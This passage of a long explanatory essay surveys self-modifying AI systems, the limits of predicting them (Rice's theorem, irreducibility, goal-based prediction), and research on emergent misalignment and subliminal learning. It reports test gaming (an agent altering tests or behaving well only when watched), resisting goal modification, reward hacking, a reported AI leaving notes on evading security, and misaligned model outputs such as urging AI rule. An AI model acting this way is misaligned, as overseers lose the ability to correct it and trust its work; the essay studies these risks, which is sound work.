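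When the researchers kept the improver from changing, typical scores were 0% on paper review and 0.213 on robot rewards. The Darwin Gödel Machine did well on these tasks only after people rewrote its diagnosis instructions to suit them. It then scored 59% on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. The hyperagents scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a hyperagent's improver remained useful on an unfamiliar task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They gave each improver 50 rounds and didn't let it modify itself further. The original improver typically produced no grader that scored above 0%. Improvers from the earlier runs produced graders with a typical accuracy of 63%. When they transferred the improver without the part that did the old tasks, the typical accuracy was 62%.

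Earlier experience mostly gave the hyperagents a head start. In 200-round runs where they could keep modifying themselves, those that began from scratch reached 61% and those with earlier experience reached 64%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

People can read much of what the improvers added to themselves. One wrote a component called PerformanceTracker, which records the score of each generation of agents and compares the average of the latest five with that of the previous five. Another kept notes on what it had tried. It noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced, and it recommended combining their strengths. It later noted that a change had gone too far and made the agent accept 94% of papers.

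These notes are as easy to follow as a colleague's, but they can still be wrong. Generation 55 had an accuracy of 63% and generation 64 had 61%, but each figure comes from at most 100 papers, so the difference could easily be chance. A reader would need to check the note against the data before accepting its account of which generation was better.

### Why evolved code can look like a person's

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs to solve problems that people give it, rather than rewriting itself. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and a way to score solutions. A language model then repeatedly alters some of the better programs, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The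 user ends up with source code, whereas Thompson's experiment produced a string of 1,800 bits.

A language model's proposals tend to be readable because it learned from code that people wrote for other people. It usually uses meaningful names, comments and familiar structures. It can also start from a purpose that a reader can recover, such as fixing a diagnosed failure, whereas a random mutation has no purpose. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes language models in this role as "intelligent mutation operators".

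Earlier self-modifying systems often had to search through raw weights or code close to machine instructions. Ren and colleagues argue that natural language makes the search easier by greatly reducing the number of changes worth trying. Changes written in natural language are also easier for people to read.

However, this readability comes from the model's training and its prompts. Selecting only for scores does nothing to preserve it, as with Thompson's circuit. Human programmers, by contrast, have to satisfy reviewers and maintainers. Useless code can also accumulate, as it did in one of FunSearch's programs.

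In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified the rules it used to solve problems, but it depended on its user to interpret the output and discard unproductive rules. Automatic scoring now does much of that work, so an agent can keep modifying itself even if nobody reads its code.

Some pressure to keep the code readable remains, because the agent has to work with it. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that can no longer edit code, and an agent that has trouble following its own code will probably produce fewer good offspring. But this pressure favours code that a language model can follow, and a model may be able to work with files that a person would find too long or messy.

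AlphaEvolve can also use program length and complexity to keep a variety of programs in its database. This could help keep short programs alongside long ones, but it doesn't favour the short ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine could become more transparent if its score rewarded transparency, much as the rock-paper-scissors study rewarded simple programs.

A good scoring method is hard to write even without that extra aim. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

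A readable program can also mislead readers about what mattered in the search. Pelleriti and colleagues studied four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. For each of 36 occasions when a run set a new best score, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically achieved 76% of the original score. Much of a careful explanation of the original program might therefore describe details that arose by chance.

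A related difficulty is that someone can read a numerical setting, such as 0.37, without learning why it works better than 0.35. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard method to adjust only their numbers. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

### What stays opaque

The language model inside the agent stays opaque even if the scaffold is clear. Zhang and colleagues tried the best scaffold from their SWE-bench run with other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0% of the tasks, up from 23.0% with the original scaffold. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5%, up from 19.0%. The same edits added 10 percentage points for one model and about 40 for the other, and a reader can't explain that difference from the code alone.

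People also can't tell from an edit why the model proposed it. The model may give a reason, and the Darwin Gödel Machine prompts it for one, but that reason may not be what led to the edit. A person can still judge whether the edit makes sense, as a code reviewer does without knowing what went on in the programmer's brain.

An agent that changed its own weights would be much less readable than one that rewrote only its code. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent could rewrite its training program and use it to update the model. People could read the new program, but they would need interpretability methods to study the updated network.

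Even edits in plain English can be hard to understand in combination. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, one mathematics grader gave each solution 7 points if it was correct, 6 if it was almost correct, 1 for partial progress and 0 otherwise. One edit added an instruction to the grader's prompt that a score of 6 should be rare, at about 5% of solutions. A later edit left that instruction in place but added that the grader should give a 6 whenever it was in doubt about a 7, and that most good solutions have minor gaps and deserve a 6.

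A person can understand each of these instructions but can't tell from the text which one the model will follow for a particular solution. Someone who read only the latest edit would have trouble noticing the conflict, because one of the conflicting instructions was already in the prompt.

An agent's history can also be misleading. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best grader in one run seemed to need only five edits, but those edits drew on insights and tools from earlier generations. Someone who read only the five would miss part of the reason they worked. They had already warned in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic".

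### Explanations that expire

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or about one every four hours. If a person needed a day to explain each agent, about six more would appear in that time. This pace is manageable because each new agent differs from its parent by only one main change.

An agent that modifies itself while it works is harder to track. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose agents can rewrite their scaffolds in the middle of a task. An agent diagnosing a fault in an online service could build a new diagnostic tool, change which information it passes to the model, and then continue the diagnosis. It can also change how it decides when to make improvements. An engineer who read the agent's code at the start of the task could have an outdated explanation of how it works by the end.

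Agents that had revised their scaffolds passed the same share of new tasks as the original version and cost 61% less to run. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Exo has also handled on the order of 10,000 tasks in production.

Exo's designers made the changes easier to trace by dividing the software into two layers. The agent starts with about 1,000 lines of code that it can rewrite. It cannot change the other 20,000 or so lines, so an explanation of those stays valid. The protected layer keeps a permanent record of the agent's messages, actions and version changes, and saves earlier versions of the code. An investigator can therefore find out which version was running when something went wrong, and explain that version even if the agent has since replaced it.

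The record helps people review changes afterwards, but nobody has to understand a new version before the agent starts using it. By default, a separate program called the guardian checks only that the code builds before activating a new version. Krentsel and colleagues say that a stricter guardian could monitor the new version's behaviour for longer. Developers could also require a person's approval, but the agent would have to wait for it.

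### Code that nobody reads

The amount of code is a separate problem, because people may never read all of a large program even if it stops changing. More readers help with this, but they may not help when an explanation takes longer to work out than the agent takes to change.

The 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected contain 10,672 different programs. At ten minutes per program, one person would need about 44 working weeks to read them all. Reading only the ancestors of the best program would take less time, but the reader would miss whatever the system tried and abandoned.

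AI companies face the same problem with the code they use to build AI. Schlak reports that Anthropic says its developers use AI to write more than 80% of the code for its AI systems. They have to check this code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

In the same article, Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, says that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He means that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Until it is, developers who use AI to write more code will also have more code to check. Any code they skip will still be readable, but nobody will know what it does.

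The article also describes text that was probably easy to understand but hard to find. Citing several sources, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had discovered notes that one of the company's AI systems had left deep in its technical infrastructure. The notes reportedly described how future versions could get around internal security measures. If the report is accurate, the notes were dangerous mainly while nobody knew to look for them.

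AI can also help people read these edits. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort edits into their nine types, then compared its labels with a person's on a sample of 200. The labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the sample. The model did badly on only one type, edits that made a program rely on outside software. Those edits were rare, but they were the type most strongly associated with a higher score.

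## Can behaviour be predicted without understanding the mechanism?

People might be able to predict what a self-modifying AI will do even if they can't explain it or can't read its edits as fast as it makes them. Some researchers think mathematics limits such predictions. Their arguments usually start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

### What no program can check

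Rice proved that no method can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file. The proof doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which anyone can check with a search.

His theorem builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. The mathematician Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every program. Suppose someone wrote a checker that always got it right. Another programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The checker would be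 wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

Now suppose someone had an infallible test for whether a program will ever delete a file. They could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program, A, that may or may not stop.
2. Write another program, B, that runs A in a simulation where A can't touch any real files. If A stops, B deletes a file.
3. Apply the test to B.

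B deletes a file only if A stops, so the test's result for B would show whether A stops. No method can determine this for every A, so the infallible test can't exist. The same argument applies to other kinds of behaviour, including anything that somebody might define as unsafe.

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. They assumed that such an AI could run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, disputes their conclusion.

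### What the theorem leaves open

Rice ruled out a method that works for every program, but engineers usually need to know about a particular one. As CSER points out, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, yet mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers specified, which is much harder.

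Programmers can write a program so that such a proof is possible. For example, if they use only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, the program is sure to stop. They can also use a checker that sometimes gives no result, and run only the programs it approves. They would reject some harmless programs, but they wouldn't need the infallible checker that Rice ruled out.

CSER responds to the assumption that an AI will run any program by saying that engineers could build one that won't. That would seriously restrict coding agents, which are useful largely because they write and run new programs. But operators can limit what a program does without analysing it. If they stop every program after a million steps, they know that it will halt. If a bug-free operating system blocks every request to delete a file, no program the agent writes will delete one. Harm to people is much harder to limit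 this way, because nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a computer to check.

In practice, the number of cases to check is often a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem, which assumes unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle someone could watch until it did. But Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, calculated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states. Language models raise a similar problem. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so that calculation always finishes. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts, compared with the 65,536 tests Hillis needed to be certain about a sorting network.

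A proof also applies only to the code it was written for. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that a self-improving program would need a new safety proof each time it changed itself. He suspects that slightly modified code would be easier to prove safe than completely new code.

An AI could perhaps supply a new proof along with its new code. People could rely on the proof without understanding it, because a computer can check each step. Mathematicians already have to decide how they feel about this kind of certainty. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution to a century-old math*, Brumfiel (2026) reports on a correct solution that people may never understand.

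### A program that rewrites one of its own lines

Self-modification might seem to make prediction impossible in some new way, since the rules themselves change. A very small program shows why it doesn't. The program keeps a running total, which starts at 0:

1. Add 2 to the total.
2. If the total is more than 5, change line 1 to "Subtract 1 from the total".
3. If the total is 0, stop. Otherwise, go back to line 1.

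The total rises to 2, 4 and then 6. Line 2 then rewrites line 1, and the total falls by 1 at a time until it reaches 0 and the program stops. Someone who assumed line 1 would stay the same would expect the total to rise forever.

A programmer could get the same behaviour without any self-modification. The new version would also store a direction, which starts as "up". Line 1 would add 2 if the direction is up and subtract 1 if it is down, and line 2 would change the direction to "down" instead of rewriting anything. The two versions would produce the same sequence of totals.

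A computer can run any self-modifying program with an interpreter, which is a program that reads the current line from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. The interpreter treats the lines as data, so it never changes even when they do. A fixed program can therefore do whatever a self-modifying program does, given the right data, and Rice's theorem already covers fixed programs.

Proofs are still possible too. The little program must stop, because the total rises until it passes 5, line 1 then changes permanently, and the total falls by 1 each time until it reaches 0.

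Turing gave essentially this answer in 1950. He noted that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because learning appears to change the machine's rules, yet those rules ought to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change. Learning changes only less ambitious rules, which he described as "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the procedure for making them stays the same.

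He had also explained how a computer could store rules that it can change. In his example, the number 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302. The last two digits, 17, stand for this operation. The machine keeps its instructions in the same store as the numbers it works on, so one instruction can change another. If an instruction added 1 to this one, the last two digits would become 18, and the machine would carry out a different operation.

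An AI agent also runs on fixed rules, such as those of its processor, but knowing these rules is very little help in predicting what it will do. Self-modification can make a program much harder to read. According to Yampolskiy, programmers typically use self-modifying code for this purpose, either to protect software from reverse engineering or to hide viruses from antivirus software.

An AI that accepted only changes it could prove safe would face another logical problem, which Yampolskiy includes among the possible obstacles to self-improvement. According to Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. The AI might therefore be unable to prove the reliability of a successor that reasons the same way. An outside observer willing to make stronger assumptions would not have this difficulty.

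### When nobody can skip ahead

The little program is easy to predict because a reader can skip ahead. Once the total starts to fall from 6, it will reach 0 in six more rounds. Many programs offer no obvious shortcut. Turing wrote such a program for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict how it would respond to a number they hadn't tried.

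Turing's challenge allowed people to see only the replies. Anyone with a copy of the program could have predicted a reply perfectly by entering the same number and waiting two seconds. People with a copy of an AI can do the same, but the copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, including any random numbers. To predict a month of an agent's work in detail, they would have to know everything it would encounter that month.

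They would also need enough time. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by going through every step. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* gives the orbit of an idealised planet as an example of the opposite. We can use a formula to find the planet's position after a million orbits without calculating the orbits in between.

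Wolfram's favourite example of apparent irreducibility is rule 30, a cellular automaton in which a computer fills in a grid of cells row by row according to a fixed rule. Each cell is black or white, and its colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell directly above and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the new cell copies the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour to that neighbour. Below a single black cell, the next three rows are BBB, BBWWB and BBWBBBB, with white cells on either side.

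The Rule 30 pattern soon looks random in many places, especially down the centre column. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offers $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about that column. One is whether its *n*th cell can be found with an amount of work that grows more slowly than *n*. The direct method is to fill in all the cells that could affect it, and the number of these grows in proportion to *n*<sup>2</sup>.

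Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so the irreducibility of rule 30 is still a conjecture. Mathematicians don't even know whether the centre column eventually repeats. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (September 2026) ruled out the simplest possibility, that the column settles on one colour, but left all the longer repeating patterns open.

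Irreducibility might also prevent an AI from fully predicting itself. Yampolskiy argues that an AI would need all its memory for a complete simulation of itself, which would leave nowhere to record the result. Adding memory wouldn't help, because the AI would have to simulate the new memory too. But the argument applies only to a complete simulation. People can predict fairly well how they will behave at the dentist, even though they cannot simulate their own brains.

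### Easier questions about the same system

A system may be unpredictable in detail but easy to predict in other respects. Someone who had to guess how many of the first billion cells in rule 30's centre column are black would probably say half. According to Wolfram, the number is 500,025,038, so the guess is off by about 0.005%. Nobody has proved that the two colours even out in the long run (another of the prize questions), but the guess is useful without a proof.

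Physicists routinely rely on this kind of prediction. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but anyone can predict that the room's temperature will be about the same in a minute.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied how often less detailed predictions are possible. They took the 256 simplest cellular automata, which include rule 30, and divided their cells into blocks. For each automaton, they looked for another rule that would correctly predict some feature of the blocks without keeping track of every cell. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256.

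One success was rule 146, which also produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether all three cells were black. An all-black block will still be all black three steps later only if the blocks on either side of it are also all black. A row of nine such blocks therefore loses the block at each end every three steps, shrinking to seven, five, three, one and then none. Someone can predict that the row will be gone after 15 steps without knowing anything about the complicated pattern around it.

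They also found that in rule 110, the pattern 01010 (with 1 for black and 0 for white) can never appear after the starting row. Five cells depend on only seven cells in the row above, so anyone can check all 128 possibilities and find that none produces it. This holds even though rule 110 can carry out any computation if someone sets up its starting row correctly, which means that Rice's theorem applies and no method can answer every question about its behaviour.

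People would like to have this sort of guarantee about an AI, that a specific thing will never happen however complicated the rest of its behaviour becomes. But it is hard to find a guarantee that matters. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the resulting prediction for rule 110 trivial. They failed to find the kind of simpler description they were looking for in 16 rules, 12 of which were rules 30, 45 and 106 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. They didn't know whether they had lacked computing power or whether no such description of these rules exists.

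Partly understanding a mechanism can show which easier questions can be answered reliably. Thompson and his colleague, for example, judged that their evolved circuit would probably keep working, though they couldn't explain how it registered the length of a pulse.

### Predicting from goals

If a system pursues a goal, an observer can often predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its parts, by working out what would best serve that goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits or reading its program, but it is much easier to treat the computer as a player that knows the position and wants to win, and then look for its best move. This can work whether or not the computer really wants anything, as long as it behaves as if it does.

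A weak player can't use this method to predict a strong player's moves, because the weak player doesn't know which moves are best. Yudkowsky points out that the weak player can still predict the result. Someone who knows little about chess would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, whichever move looks good to them, but can confidently expect Kasparov to win if the two play each other. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, a chess program far better than any human.

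Chess players measure this kind of confidence with Elo ratings, which they gain or lose according to their results. The expected score counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−rating lead / 400</sup>)

With equal ratings, each player's expected score is 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 0.76. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent of 10 is −2, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. To reach that score, the stronger player must win at least 98% of games, even if all the others are draws. The formula uses only past results, so it works equally well for a person, a program that engineers can explain and a trained network that nobody can explain.

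It is possible to predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near that temperature by turning the heating on or off as conditions change, but predicting when the heating will come on requires knowing the weather and how many people will visit. Similarly, an unexpected reply changes a skilled chess player's next move but usually not the result.

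A serious limitation of this kind of prediction is that it doesn't cover how the goal will be reached. In Yudkowsky's example, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive. However, the visitor can't predict from the friend's goal alone whether the friend will break the speed limit. In chess, any legal route to a win will do, but people who give an AI a goal in the real world usually care a great deal about how it gets there.

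### Would self-improvement make an AI more rational?

A system is easiest to predict from its goals when its choices are consistent. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would tend to become consistent even if they didn't start that way.

Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has C, it will pay a little to exchange it for B, then pay again to exchange B for A, and again to exchange A for C. It then has C again, but less money. An AI that noticed this and could modify itself would have a reason to remove the inconsistency, since the money could have helped it get other things it wanted.

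Yampolskiy describes how Omohundro applied similar reasoning to an AI's internal organisation, in what Omohundro called the balance drive. If extra memory would improve an AI's performance more than extra processing speed, the AI gains by shifting resources from speed to memory until extra memory and extra speed would help equally. An economist could predict the direction of this shift without knowing how the AI works, much as economists predict that a firm will buy less of a material when its price goes up.

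If Omohundro is right, self-modification could make an AI harder to explain but easier to predict. But his argument requires an AI that already has goals, notices when its choices conflict and can find a modification that fixes the problem. An AI that is opaque to itself may be unable to do the last two. It also has little reason to remove an inconsistency that never leaves it worse off. People have inconsistent preferences all their lives, partly because few ever meet anyone who offers a series of trades that exploits the inconsistency.

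### Hidden and changing goals

The main objection to relying on goals is that people have to know what the goals are. In chess, the rules define winning, and engineers build or train the program to win. A language model's training rewards certain behaviour, but different goals can lead to that behaviour.

A coding agent that aims to fix faults in software and one that aims only to make the software pass its tests would behave alike on most tasks, because fixing the fault is usually the way to pass the test. An observer could watch them complete thousands of tasks and still not know which was which. The difference would appear only when an agent had an easier way to pass, such as altering the test. An agent with a reason to hide its goal could make the difference harder to find by leaving the test alone whenever someone might be watching.

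Researchers might be able to tell the agents apart by looking inside their networks. But they would then need to understand at least part of the mechanism, and predicting from goals was supposed to make that unnecessary.

People can predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes an example from Arbital, an online reference work, about people who discover a huge alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but if they find superconducting cables, they can guess that it needs to move electricity efficiently. Similarly, an AI with almost any ambitious goal would probably find energy and computing power useful. Predictions like this are quite general, though, and even the most popular ones are open to dispute. Salib, for example, argues that an AI might not want to improve itself.

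Goals also have to be stable. Omohundro argued that an AI would try to protect its goals, because a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. An AI that wants to cure a disease, for instance, has a reason to refuse a modification that would make it lose interest in medicine.

However, an AI that wants to keep its goal might still change it by accident if it can't tell which modifications would affect that goal. A programmer can put a goal in a separate file and prevent the rest of the program from editing it. Yampolskiy asks whether self-improving software would need a protected section of this kind. A trained network has no known separate section that contains its goals, so retraining it to be better at programming might also change what it aims for, and an AI that was opaque to itself might not notice.

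Yampolskiy describes two other ways goals could become unreliable. Small errors that don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they could accumulate over many versions, as mutations do, and eventually affect how the system judges its successors. An AI might also discover that it can modify itself to receive its reward without doing the work the reward was for. Its makers would then be wrong to predict that it would keep working.

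Past results have the same weakness. An Elo rating measures the version that played the games, so a program that has since rewritten itself needs a new rating based on new games.

### Does superior intelligence make an AI unpredictable?

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an AI that is more intelligent than people, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

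He suggests as a rough guide that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. As practical evidence, he cites the unpredictable moves of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later game-playing program.

The proof works only if the person has to predict every decision. A club player can often predict that Stockfish will recapture when its queen is taken, despite being a much weaker player. The proof also assumes that the person predicts unaided. An engineer who runs a copy of an AI may correctly predict a decision that she could never have reached herself, because the copy computes it for her.

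Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance and can often predict outcomes. He also quotes several people who were more optimistic. Bostrom thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He added that their creators might be able to influence their values, which would largely determine what they did with the world. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

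How much people can rule out depends on how well they understand the situation. According to another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, chemists know enough to be confident that even an extremely intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. People understand human psychology much less well, so an AI might find ways to influence them that nobody has imagined. The same source points out that people in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated what people in the 20th would be able to do, although their brains were much the same.

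An AI that is less capable than people overall could still surprise them if it searched among solutions that people rarely consider. Thompson's circuit, for example, had no intelligence, yet it solved its problem in a way that his fellow engineers would never have tried.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but safety doesn't always require people to predict every action. Sometimes they only need to know which actions are available. Stockfish's users can't predict its moves, but they can be confident that it won't empty their bank accounts, because it only outputs information about chess. An agent that can write code, send messages and modify itself has far more options, so people can rule out much less just by knowing what it is connected to.

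## How well can the effects of a single modification be predicted?

A self-modifying AI keeps replacing the version that people have observed, so the practical test of its opacity is whether anyone can predict what a particular change will do.

Mechanics can often predict the effects of a single modification to a car. If the owner fits larger wheels, a mechanic who knows that the speedometer counts turns of the axle can predict that it will read too low, even though nobody changed the speedometer. Someone who didn't know how a speedometer works could make the same prediction after seeing speedometers read too low on a few other cars with larger wheels. With neither an explanation nor a record of similar changes, the owner would probably discover the error only after driving the car.

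### Training on insecure code

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues found a side effect of this kind by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they briefly trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws.

The model then behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs are superior to humans and should rule the world. When a user said they were bored, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

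The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing the model's answers, because those answers were interesting. The team had fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer figure.

Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the other control, in which the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. An auditor who looked only at the code therefore couldn't have told which of the two flawed-code datasets was dangerous.

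Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results that included the real ones. Owain Evans, a member of the team, wrote in a thread quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

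Some people said afterwards that the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who thought that a model trained to undermine people in one area would naturally do so in others. The survey is better evidence of what experts expected, because its participants didn't know which results were real.

### Did an explanation make the effect predictable?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used features much like those Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and checked which became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment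 in the fine-tuned models.

They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, including malicious ones. Acting more like a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning. It also changes what the model says about humanity and what it advises bored people to do.

This fits their finding that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination.

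The toxic persona feature also provided an early warning. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, but their tests didn't detect misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, this warning came after fine-tuning, and the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misaligned models.

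To forecast the effect of training, Nadaf calculated how much the first step would shift a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba towards misaligned answers on each of 75 groups of questions. These forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the answers had shifted by various later points in training.

However, the calculation mostly identified questions whose answers were easy to shift, whatever the training data. By one measure, a first training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. Nadaf also prevented misalignment completely by blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning, but then the model didn't learn the narrow behaviour either.

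The persona explanation also doesn't predict which models will show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in just one, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it while keeping, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task.

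Details that seem irrelevant can also change a modification's effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently instant recovery from misalignment was largely due to the length of the answers in the training data. *Position* (2026) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

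### Forecasts made before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects can be predicted before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on datasets from a pool of 32 and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A forecaster estimated the probability that a given dataset would make a given failure noticeably more common in a given model. The test cases used models and datasets that the forecasting methods had not trained on.

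A forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a case where the failure increased than to a case where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models, shown a description of the case and 100 of the training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would know itself well enough to choose its own improvements. But these models were weaker than the leading ones, so they may have been poor forecasters in general.

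Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting up the problem. A language model investigated the dataset and rated how strongly the data pushed towards the failure in question and towards any failure on the list. A simple statistical formula combined these two ratings with how common the failure had been after other fine-tuning runs and how often the model being fine-tuned already showed it. This system scored 0.801. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 69.7% of the time.

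The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for the push towards any failure at all. Chen and colleagues had included that rating because earlier research suggested that broad personas, not particular topics, drive emergent misalignment. The explanation therefore helped them choose what to measure, though it couldn't produce a forecast on its own. Their system also beat forecasters with access to results from weaker models trained on the same data.

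They measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ a lot in which behaviours changed, so someone could predict the overall rate correctly and still miss the most important change.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

An auditor who reads a dataset of insecure code can see that something is wrong with it, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

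*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on those sequences. The student now names owls when asked about animals, even if the researchers filter out every reference to owls before fine-tuning.

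Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student had in common at the start. For small changes, the main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose that *d* is the change in weights that gave the teacher its love of owls, and *J* is a table of how much each weight affects each output on the number sequences. The teacher's outputs on those sequences then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the square of that difference, it moves the student's weights in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by *d*:

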